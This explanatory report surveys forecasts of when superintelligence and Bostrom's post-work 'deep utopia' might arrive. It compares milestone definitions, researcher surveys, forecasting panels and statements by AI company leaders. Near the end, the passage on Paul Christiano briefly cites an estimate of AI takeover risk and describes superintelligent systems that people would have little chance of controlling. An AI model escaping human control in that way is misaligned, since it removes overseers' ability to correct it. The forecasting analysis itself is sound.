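# When superintelligence and a post-work "deep utopia" might arrive: the forecasts and what they rest on

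## What do "superintelligence" and "deep utopia" mean, and which arrival does a forecast date?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies have published arrival dates ranging from 2027 to the second half of the century. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about the dangers in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he imagines life afterwards if all goes well, in a "solved world" where human effort serves no practical purpose and human nature itself is malleable. Superintelligence and deep utopia are separate events. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom said that humanity could in principle get most of the benefits of such a world without advanced AI, by writing a separate program for each task, but he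 thought the realistic route runs through AI.

Headlines tend to give one year for all of these arrivals. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". (An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which each AI improves the next, faster each time.) In the post, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers is likely to arrive during 2027, on the stated assumption that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of an AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Neither event is superintelligence as defined above.

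The meaning of "superintelligence" also varies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post on the same update, sees a substantial chance of "superintelligence" in 2027, but counts an AI that can take over AI research as superintelligence. Mowshowitz also distinguishes several meanings of "timelines": the time until a system with given capabilities exists, the time until it has some effect on the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The first could come years before the second.

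### The milestones and their tests

The table lists seven milestones in the order writers usually place them. Most of the definitions come from the AI Futures Project. Those for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour come from a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts.

| Milestone | Test | Work covered |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Coding at an AI company |
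| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would choose the AI over a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI | AI research as a whole |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | No agreed test; roughly, AI matches capable humans | Most cognitive work |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Every task |
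| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Every occupation |

An Automated Coder writes the software for experiments but need not know which experiments are worth running. A Superhuman AI Researcher also has that skill, which forecasters call research taste. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines the tests for both through a thought experiment. A present-day AI company loses all its human coders, and the AI can use 5% of the company's computing power. If the work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, the system is an Automated Coder. The test for research taste allows 1% of the computing power and compares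 the AI with a staff of human researchers who are each as skilled as the best one. Without these limits, an AI that needed an impractical amount of computing power could pass the tests.

Some milestones have kept their names while their definitions changed. In April 2025, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defined a Superhuman AI Researcher as a system that equals the top human in the field, works faster, and is cheap enough for a company to run many copies. In practice, this meant matching a company's best researchers if they were thirty times as fast and thirty times as numerous. The current version drops both multipliers. A forecast for this milestone made in early 2025 therefore refers to a harder achievement than one made in late 2026, and a reader who compares the two dates directly will misjudge how far the forecasters have moved.

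AGI is the most familiar term in the table and the least useful for dating anything. The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using it because people define it differently, and keeps it only as a loose label for the whole group of milestones. When its members chart their past AGI forecasts, they take the term to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which has a much more definite test. Placed in the present-day economy with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, the system must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not automate them all at once, since there may be too few chips, but it must be able to automate any tenth of them at once with half of the country's AI-relevant computing power. Other forecasters set a lower bar for AGI, so two people who both predict "AGI by 2030" may disagree about what AI will be able to do by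 then.

For superintelligence the AI Futures Project puts a number on "much better". The gap between the AI and the best human has to be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional:

s(AI) − s(best) = 2 × [s(best) − s(median)]

Here s is the number of standard deviations above the median of a very large imagined population of people who have all trained for the task. Since the median is zero, the formula reduces to s(AI) = 3 × s(best). If the best practitioner of some skill is 5 standard deviations above the median, or about one person in 3.5 million, a superintelligence would be at 15. No human population contains anyone near that level to compare the machine with, so people may well still dispute whether superintelligence has arrived long after the fact. The definition does make clear how much further off this event is than an AI that beats the experts.

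Forecasts for the two labour milestones seem to depend heavily on how the question is worded. The AI Futures Project reports that the median dates from the 2023 survey of researchers were 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can take over every occupation. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that reach the first milestone ought to be able to reach the second as well, yet the two dates are 69 years apart.

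The milestones also need not arrive in the order the table lists them. HLMI covers "every task", which on a plain reading includes plumbing and surgery, whereas the tests for Top-Expert-Dominating AI and superintelligence cover only work that a person could do from a desk at home. Superintelligence could therefore arrive before HLMI, while robots still cannot rewire a house. Both labour milestones concern what machines *could* do, and employers might take years to put them to use.

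### Bostrom's utopias and the two kinds of redundancy

None of these milestones is a utopia, and Bostrom's book is about what lies beyond them. Most earlier utopian writing, as the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts in its *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, describes "shallow" utopias, in which the familiar problems remain and society handles them better. Scarcity persists, for instance, but the government distributes resources fairly. Bostrom arranges the possibilities by how much of the human condition they remove. Smith, in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a reader's review, lists five types:

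1. A governance and culture utopia has good institutions and customs, whether feminist, Marxist or of some other kind.
2. In a post-scarcity utopia resources are abundant, but people still have to work to put them to use.
3. In a post-work utopia nobody has to sell their labour.
4. In a post-instrumental utopia people need not make an effort even for their own private ends.
5. In a plastic utopia people can configure anything as they like, their bodies and mental states included.

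*AI and the meaning of life*, Cuthbertson's interview with Bostrom for The Independent, gives the last four in the same order. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, however, uses "post-scarcity" for a world in which technology does all economically valuable work at almost no cost, which on Smith's list is already post-work. The difference matters a great deal for forecast dates, because a society could be very rich and still need most adults to work.

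Bostrom draws the book's main distinction between the third type and the fourth. Shallow redundancy is the loss of paid work because machines do virtually every job. According to Matthew Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers this problem "relatively superficial" and answers it with a culture of leisure that would teach people to enjoy hobbies, conversation, nature and the arts. Deep redundancy undermines the hobbies too. In two examples Hammerton takes from the book, a person without a job can still run to keep fit or study to learn a language, but would need to do neither if tiny machines conditioned the body overnight and an AI could write the language directly into the brain. Bostrom extends the argument to raising children, Cuthbertson reports, because a superintelligent AI might make a better parent than the child's own.

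Redundancy in either sense would still leave people wanting things they don't have. Bostrom pointed out to Clearer Thinking that two billionaires who each want the largest yacht in the world cannot both have it, however rich the world becomes. With some exceptions, people could no longer get more by working, because no one would hire a human when an AI does the job better and more cheaply. Competition for rank also limits the plastic utopia, because not everyone can come first in a contest. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) places this limit among the exceptions to technology's control. People could still choose to do difficult things. Golfers already rule out carrying the ball to the hole by hand, and Bostrom expects people in a solved world to set themselves goals with similar restrictions on the means.

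Full automation of labour would make a post-work world technically possible, but that world would be a utopia only if people without wages had some other income. The Bayesian Investor blog's *Book review* suggests that capital and land could supply it "if things go well". Deep utopia also requires that effort have no practical use even outside the economy. Bostrom connects it with technological maturity, a state in which people have developed nearly every important technology that physics allows.

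Bostrom's own summary of the book gives no year for deep utopia, and none of the reviewers cited here reports one. The scenario is conditional on humanity developing superintelligence safely, governing it well and making good use of the wealth and powers that follow. In the book's opening pages, as Hammerton quotes them, the closest Bostrom comes to a date is writing that civilization "looks to be approaching a critical juncture". In the interview with Clearer Thinking, Bostrom said that humanity might reach a solved or plastic world "perhaps not long after the machine intelligence transition, if things go well". This gives only a vague interval after a transition whose own date is disputed. Other writers have offered timings of their own, which are not Bostrom's forecasts. Cuthbertson writes that this future could be "years or millennia away", the *Book review* refers to the distant future,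 and Smith thinks the coming times are nearer than they appear.

### How forecasters state a date

A careful forecast spreads probability over many years. The following distribution is invented, but it has the same shape as most forecasts of advanced AI.

| Period | Chance that the event happens in the period | Chance that it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 16% | 24% |
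| 2029 | 13% | 37% |
| 2030 | 10% | 47% |
| 2031 | 8% | 55% |
| 2032–2035 | 19% (about 5% a year) | 74% |
| 2036–2040 | 10% (2% a year) | 84% |
| 2041–2050 | 8% (under 1% a year) | 92% |
| After 2050, or never | 8% | |

The most likely single year, the mode, is 2028, but the chance that the event has happened by the end of that year is only 24%. The cumulative probability passes 50% during 2031, which is the median. The median is later than the mode because the distribution has a long right tail. The event cannot happen in the past, so the early side of the distribution covers only a year or two, while the late side extends over decades.

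Real forecasts can be more lopsided than this. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave each author's distribution for when the Automated Coder would arrive. All three have since revised their forecasts. Eli Lifland put a 10% chance on arrival by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070, so the 40 percentage points after his median are spread over four decades. Daniel Kokotajlo's corresponding dates were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. The two men work together on the same model, yet their 90% dates are forty years apart, compared with five months for their 10% dates. The AI Futures Project told a reader that one reason for the long tail is that computing power and the research workforce are expected to grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is still needed covers more calendar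 years.

Some news reports have gone wrong by confusing the mode with the median. *AI 2027* took its name from a year that its authors thought especially likely. When it appeared, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to the start of 2035. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers, including The Guardian and The Independent, compared the old mode with the new model's output, which are different statistics. With the invented distribution above, a journalist could quote 2028 one month and 2031 the next and report a three-year delay, even though the forecast had not changed.

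Some published dates are a model's output rather than the forecaster's own opinion, which also allows for the model's faults. In December 2025, Lifland's settings in the AI Futures Project's model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland adjusted this to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for training data shortages that it leaves out.

The forecasts are also conditional. The August ones assume that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", and the November ones assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments imposed a long pause in 2027 and the forecast event did not happen in 2028, that would not count against either set. An unconditional forecast must account for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose the invented distribution, which gives a 55% chance by the end of 2031, assumes no slowdown. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%,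 and the event would then have only a 20% chance of happening by that date, the overall chance is 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 20%, or 44.5%. The median therefore moves past 2031, even though the assumptions about the technology have not changed.

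## What dates do surveys of researchers and panels of forecasters give?

Surveys taken since late 2023 put the median date for AI that can match people at most kinds of work between 2030 and 2050. Researchers chosen for their publications tend to give later dates than people who work on AI safety. Nearly all the organisers asked about a milestone that would come before superintelligence, and each defined it differently. They collected the answers before the autumn of 2026, when the AI Futures Project moved its own dates earlier.

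### What AI researchers have answered

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, including the hundred most cited authors in AI. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents expected superintelligence to follow less than thirty years later. Adding that to the 50% dates gives roughly 2080 at the latest for superintelligence.

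AI Impacts later kept the term HLMI but made the test much harder by requiring the AI to handle every task, not just most professions. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, telling them to assume that science would continue without serious disruption. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier, before ChatGPT came out, had put the 50% date at 2060.

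The 2047 date comes from combining researchers' answers, so no individual need have given it. Each respondent supplied three points on a curve, for instance the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set of answers and then averaged the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a 2024 reanalysis from AI Impacts, found that taking the median of the curves instead would change the result a good deal, though its author had very little confidence that this would be an improvement. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 90%, 30% and 6%, the average is 42% and the median is 30%. Averaging gives more influence to people with extreme views, and whether that is a fault depends on whether those people know something the others don't.

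A sample drawn from publication records covers the whole field, including many people who have never trained a large model, so it probably gives later dates than a poll of staff at the leading AI companies would. Grace and colleagues took steps to limit and measure bias in who took part, but such steps cannot make researchers better at forecasting.

The 2023 survey is still the standard reference, although AI Impacts has run another. Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon", in reply to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). AI Impacts' blog listed no results from that survey in January 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field from early 2026, treats the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

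More recent work with AI researchers has concentrated on other questions. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, chosen for the diversity of their views. They were divided over when AI might start to improve itself and whether it ever will.

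### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a more regular survey in June 2025. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answers a new set of questions roughly every month. The experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute puts the same questions to about 1,400 members of the public and about 60 superforecasters, who have forecast accurately in past tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their reasoning in writing.

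The panel dated AGI in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. For this purpose, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that passes two tests:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
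- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert's answer was 80%. Panelists then gave the year in which they would expect this, if it happens. The median expert's answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

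Journalists are likely to shorten this to "experts expect AGI in 2050", which leaves out the 20% chance that the forecast's condition isn't met. The overall chance for any year is 80% of the conditional chance.

| By | Chance, supposing the panel recognises AGI before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is about 2057 if probability rises evenly between those years. This calculation multiplies the medians of two separate answers, but experts who are nearly certain of AGI this century probably also expect it sooner than doubters do. The true median of the experts' combined views could therefore differ from 2057 by some years.

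The date is also later than when AI first becomes good enough. A company might use such a system internally for some time before selling it, and a majority of the panel would then have to be persuaded. But a professional at the 90th percentile is well short of the top human expert, let alone superintelligence, which would presumably take longer. The target is also less certain because a footnote to the institute's summary describes AGI as a system that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Panelists using that harder test would have given later dates.

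The superforecasters, who had no special knowledge of AI, also gave a median probability of 80%, and their median year was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. Both groups used the same definition and made their forecasts in the same weeks.

The panel also forecasts how much AI will affect society, using the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by impact much as the Richter scale ranks earthquakes. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at Level 8 in 2040, a 24% chance of being at Level 9 and an 11% chance of being at Level 10.

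The top two levels add up to 35%, whereas the panel's AGI answers imply a chance of only slightly over 20% that AGI will have been recognised by 2040. Part of the gap may arise because the first figure uses averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the second uses medians. But some experts evidently think that AI could change the world as much as agriculture did, and could do so before most of their colleagues would agree to call it AGI. The AGI answers therefore can't be taken as a date for large social effects.

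The Forecasting Research Institute's highlights from the next two waves give no new date for AGI, but they do suggest what the experts think would come after it. In Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, panelists had to suppose that AI progress up to 2030 is rapid. In that scenario, as the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes it, AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, under that assumption, the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, against about 2% in the past two decades, and gave a one in ten chance of growth of at least 10%. These figures are modest for a world that has had such AI for twenty years. Most of the panel seems either not to expect an intelligence explosion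 or to expect very little of it to show up in economic output.

### Polls of people close to AI safety

People who think about advanced AI for a living or as a serious interest give much earlier dates. The website AI Digest ran a public forecasting survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, counted 421 respondents after filtering. The median date for HLMI was 2030, with HLMI defined as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, so it does not require robots as the AI Impacts definition does. According to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, 90% of the respondents expected HLMI by 2040, and three quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Epoch AI describes the respondents as mostly junior AI professionals whose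 views are common within the AI safety community.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, an invitation to the next round, repeats the 2030 figure rather than reporting a newer result. It also says that the group's good forecasts of 2025 test scores would "naively" suggest HLMI in 2030. But respondents with later HLMI dates forecast 2025 about as well as those with earlier ones, so this accuracy is little reason to favour 2030 over, say, 2040.

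In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invited meeting for people who work on risks to humanity's survival, polled attendees. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The poll defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy, more cheaply and better than people do them. The median date for AGI was 2033, and the median date by which respondents saw a 25% chance of it was 2030. Of the respondents, 22% gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and 73% did so for 2035. Because the definition includes much manual work, several said it had made their dates later. One put the delay at one to three years and expected robots to be the limiting factor.

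The summit's median is 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts' conditional median from the same spring, even though the summit's definition of AGI is in one respect much harder to meet, because it covers building sites and restaurants. The wording can't explain the gap, since it should have pushed the dates the other way. The choice of respondents probably explains most of it. The blogger titotal pointed out in a comment on the results that someone who thinks AGI is very far off has less reason to work on AI safety, and so is less likely to become a leader in the field and be invited. Another commenter complained that the organisers had invited people from one cluster of like-minded groups and had given them memos by its central figures to read. The organisers accepted the point about selection as fair for an event about existential risk, but doubted that the reading had swayed many answers.

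The summit respondents also agree with each other more than published researchers do. The middle half of their median dates falls between 2031 and 2036. For the AI Impacts survey, one commenter read the corresponding range off a chart as about 2045 to some year after 2120, combining the questions about tasks and occupations. Forecasters who agree on a median date can still be very uncertain individually. According to the same discussion, in January 2026 Lifland gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2165, while Kokotajlo's corresponding dates were 2027 and 2195.

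| Organiser | Answers collected | Respondents | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | Four groups of experts | AI can do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Digest | November 2024 – January 2025 | 421 volunteers, many close to AI safety | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
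| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | 59 invited attendees | AI could automate over 90% of 2025 job roles | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April – May 2026 | LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 if before 2100, about 2057 overall |

Forecasting websites and prediction markets also draw on a self-selected group, people who already find the subject interesting. On Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability distribution and revise it as news comes in, and the site combines the entries into a community forecast. Its best-known AGI question requires a single system to pass a long Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on academic and programming tests. Another question asks how long superintelligence would take to arrive after a weaker form of AGI. One critic of LEAP thinks Metaculus forecasts are routinely too optimistic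 about the speed of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* places the central estimates of prediction markets, where traders bet on such outcomes, in the 2030s as of early 2026.

### What the wording does to the answers

AI Impacts has tested the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to different respondents. Some name the year by which a milestone has a given probability (the fixed-probabilities framing), and others give the probability that it will have happened by a given year (the fixed-years framing). Both should logically give the same curve, but the fixed-years framing tends to produce later dates. Grace and colleagues therefore used both, and their 2047 median combines the results.

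The largest effect is the 69-year gap between the dates for automating all tasks and all occupations. Separate groups of respondents answered the two questions, so few could have noticed that their answers conflicted with other people's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the gap by saying that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment, but AI Impacts' definition does not require it. Some respondents may have misread the question too, since professional reviewers did.

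Another criticism is that some of the AI Impacts questions tell respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build HLMI, which not every AI researcher accepts. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich raised this in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, mainly about the questions on risk, but it matters for dates too. Someone who thinks there is a one in four chance that HLMI will never exist cannot honestly give a year by which its probability reaches 90%. LEAP avoids this problem by first asking whether AGI will come before 2100. Including the doubters moves its median from 2050 to about 2057.

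The number format can also affect the answers. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of events such as a lightning strike, had a median of 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. One of the institute's researchers has argued that this is a special difficulty with very small probabilities, which seems right. Forecasts of AGI mostly involve larger probabilities, but estimates for the earliest dates, such as the chance of superintelligence within a year, could have the same problem.

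When the institute first published LEAP results in 2025, its wording of one finding did not match the question it had asked. The question described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. In the rapid-progress scenario, it outcompetes any software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The moderate scenario lies between the two. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, but the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

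*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, showed that the report had confused three questions: how likely rapid progress is, how the panel will vote, and what percentage of the panel will choose "rapid". Panelists had answered only the last, and an expected share of the vote is not a probability. An expert who feels sure that progress will be patchy, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% while giving truly rapid progress almost no chance. Another expert might see a 51% chance of a transformation so obvious that the whole panel votes for "rapid", and a 49% chance that nothing much happens. That expert has no good way to express this view as a single share of the vote, and might write 51% or 100%.

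A co-author of the report at first defended the presentation. The institute wanted to reward accurate forecasts, which is difficult when no official statistic will ever settle whether progress was "rapid", and a later vote of the panel gives a definite result. But the institute then changed the wording in both the report and *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the post that had announced the panel. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to find the rapid scenario the closest match. The correction removes what had looked like the panel's most direct evidence about the chance of something close to superintelligence by 2030.

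The same critics also objected that even the slowest scenario included household robots that make coffee and unload the dishwasher, and AI songs as good as a major label's, so respondents who expected less had no scenario to choose. The correction does not address this. The author replied that "best matching" also covers outcomes slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached that level. Respondents disagreed even about where AI stood in 2025, which must add to the spread in their forecasts for 2040.

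Wave 8's question about AGI also depends on a future vote, but it asks for the *probability* that a majority will agree, so its 80% is an ordinary probability. The institute's researchers had used a similar question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months exchanging arguments and revising their forecasts. Participants estimated how likely Nick Bostrom was to affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists. Naming Bostrom makes it clear who decides, but it also makes the forecasts depend partly on his judgment.

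### How quickly the answers go out of date

The LEAP experts' forecasts are the most recent in the table, but one of their forecasts for the end of 2026 was nearly met before the survey closed. In the same wave, they forecast the longest time horizon that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would measure by then. The time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes with 80% success. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

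The panel has revised its views only slightly. The institute compared the answers of people who took part in both the first wave, in the summer of 2025, and the eighth, about nine months later. The experts' average forecast for AI's impact in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's ten-level scale, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than the AI experts did.

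None of the respondents had seen the evidence that came out in the autumn. Lifland and colleagues report that in November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself had caused most of the speedup. Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in Lifland's group, had until then given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The whole group now thinks one likely in 2027. Many LEAP experts might still say 2050 after seeing this evidence, particularly if they doubt that faster AI research leads quickly to a machine that can do every office job. But the AI Impacts median moved by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, and the researchers behind the 2047 figure answered more than three years ago.

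## What dates do company leaders and individual researchers give, and on what grounds?

Only some of the dates that company leaders and researchers give are for superintelligence. Company leaders who name a date mostly expect AGI, as each defines it, between 2027 and 2029. In November 2026 several people outside the companies moved to similar dates, citing METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress and a run of AI results in mathematics. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, did not find this evidence strong enough to change his forecast of full automation around 2040.

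### The heads of the AI companies

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company that became Google DeepMind, has given the most precise forecast. In November 2026 he provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). In an earlier interview, covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he defined Minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI three to six years after Minimal AGI. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human cognition, including the ability to develop new scientific theories and compose symphonies, and superintelligence comes after it on his scale.

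Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expects AGI within two to three years, which means about 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year he had said three to five years, but Kanchwala (2026) points out in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures. Hassabis counts a system as AGI only if it has the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Kanchwala quotes him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer" but reports no argument for the shorter window.

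Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, bases his forecast on scaling laws, which describe how AI's abilities grow with the computing power used to train it. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote in June that "Powerful AI" is likely if these laws continue for another year or two, which would mean mid-2027 to mid-2028. His reason is that they have held for over a decade, but he does not put a probability on their continuing. The term "Powerful AI" comes from Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where it means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can run as millions of copies. That is closer to Top-Expert-Dominating AI than to superintelligence.

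In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, estimated that superintelligence was "a few thousand days" away, but he has recently avoided dates. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on a podcast released on 6 December 2026 he agreed with people in San Francisco who think "we are on the eve of the singularity", the point at which AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it. In July he had said that the singularity was already here, judging by the headline of ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), and a year before that he had written that "the takeoff has started". It is hard to see what could prove any of these statements wrong, because the singularity has no agreed threshold, as *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) points out.

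Altman has been more specific about what life might be like afterwards. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) expected systems that find novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. He wrote that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. By 2035, people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. Three feedback loops would drive this: AI speeds up AI research, the money AI earns pays for more data centres, and robots build more robots. Altman expects work to continue. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but people would find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. He hopes that the jobs of a thousand years from now will look "very fake" to us and feel important to the people doing them. This future is closer to Bostrom's post-scarcity utopia than to a post-work one.

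### Researchers and commentators

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation, and previously led safety work at OpenAI and at the US government's AI Safety Institute. On a podcast published on 16 November, he said there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). By superintelligence he means systems that are much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he changed his mind because of METR's finding about Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. Christiano is not entirely independent, because he recently joined the board of the OpenAI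 Foundation, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts that podcast, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expects it by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly come in 2027. His definition is weaker than Christiano's, since the AI need only be as good as the best human experts in every field. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues in four steps:

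1. AI can now solve well-defined problems in mathematics that had defeated experts for decades. It took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems.
2. AI research depends on problems of this kind even more than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know which recipe trains a better model.
3. AI will therefore match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.
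4. Automated research will then squeeze so much progress into a single year that AI catches up with experts in every other field.

Patel acknowledges the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He also concedes that AI's successes lean towards tasks such as finding counterexamples, though he may be conceding too much. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted results on the 300 most-discussed open problems and found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of those humans produced over the past decade.

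The second and third steps seem weaker the more AI research differs from proving theorems. A computer can often check a formal proof quickly and with little computation, but testing a new training recipe at full scale can take weeks and a great deal of computing power. Choosing which recipes are worth testing at that scale also takes research taste.

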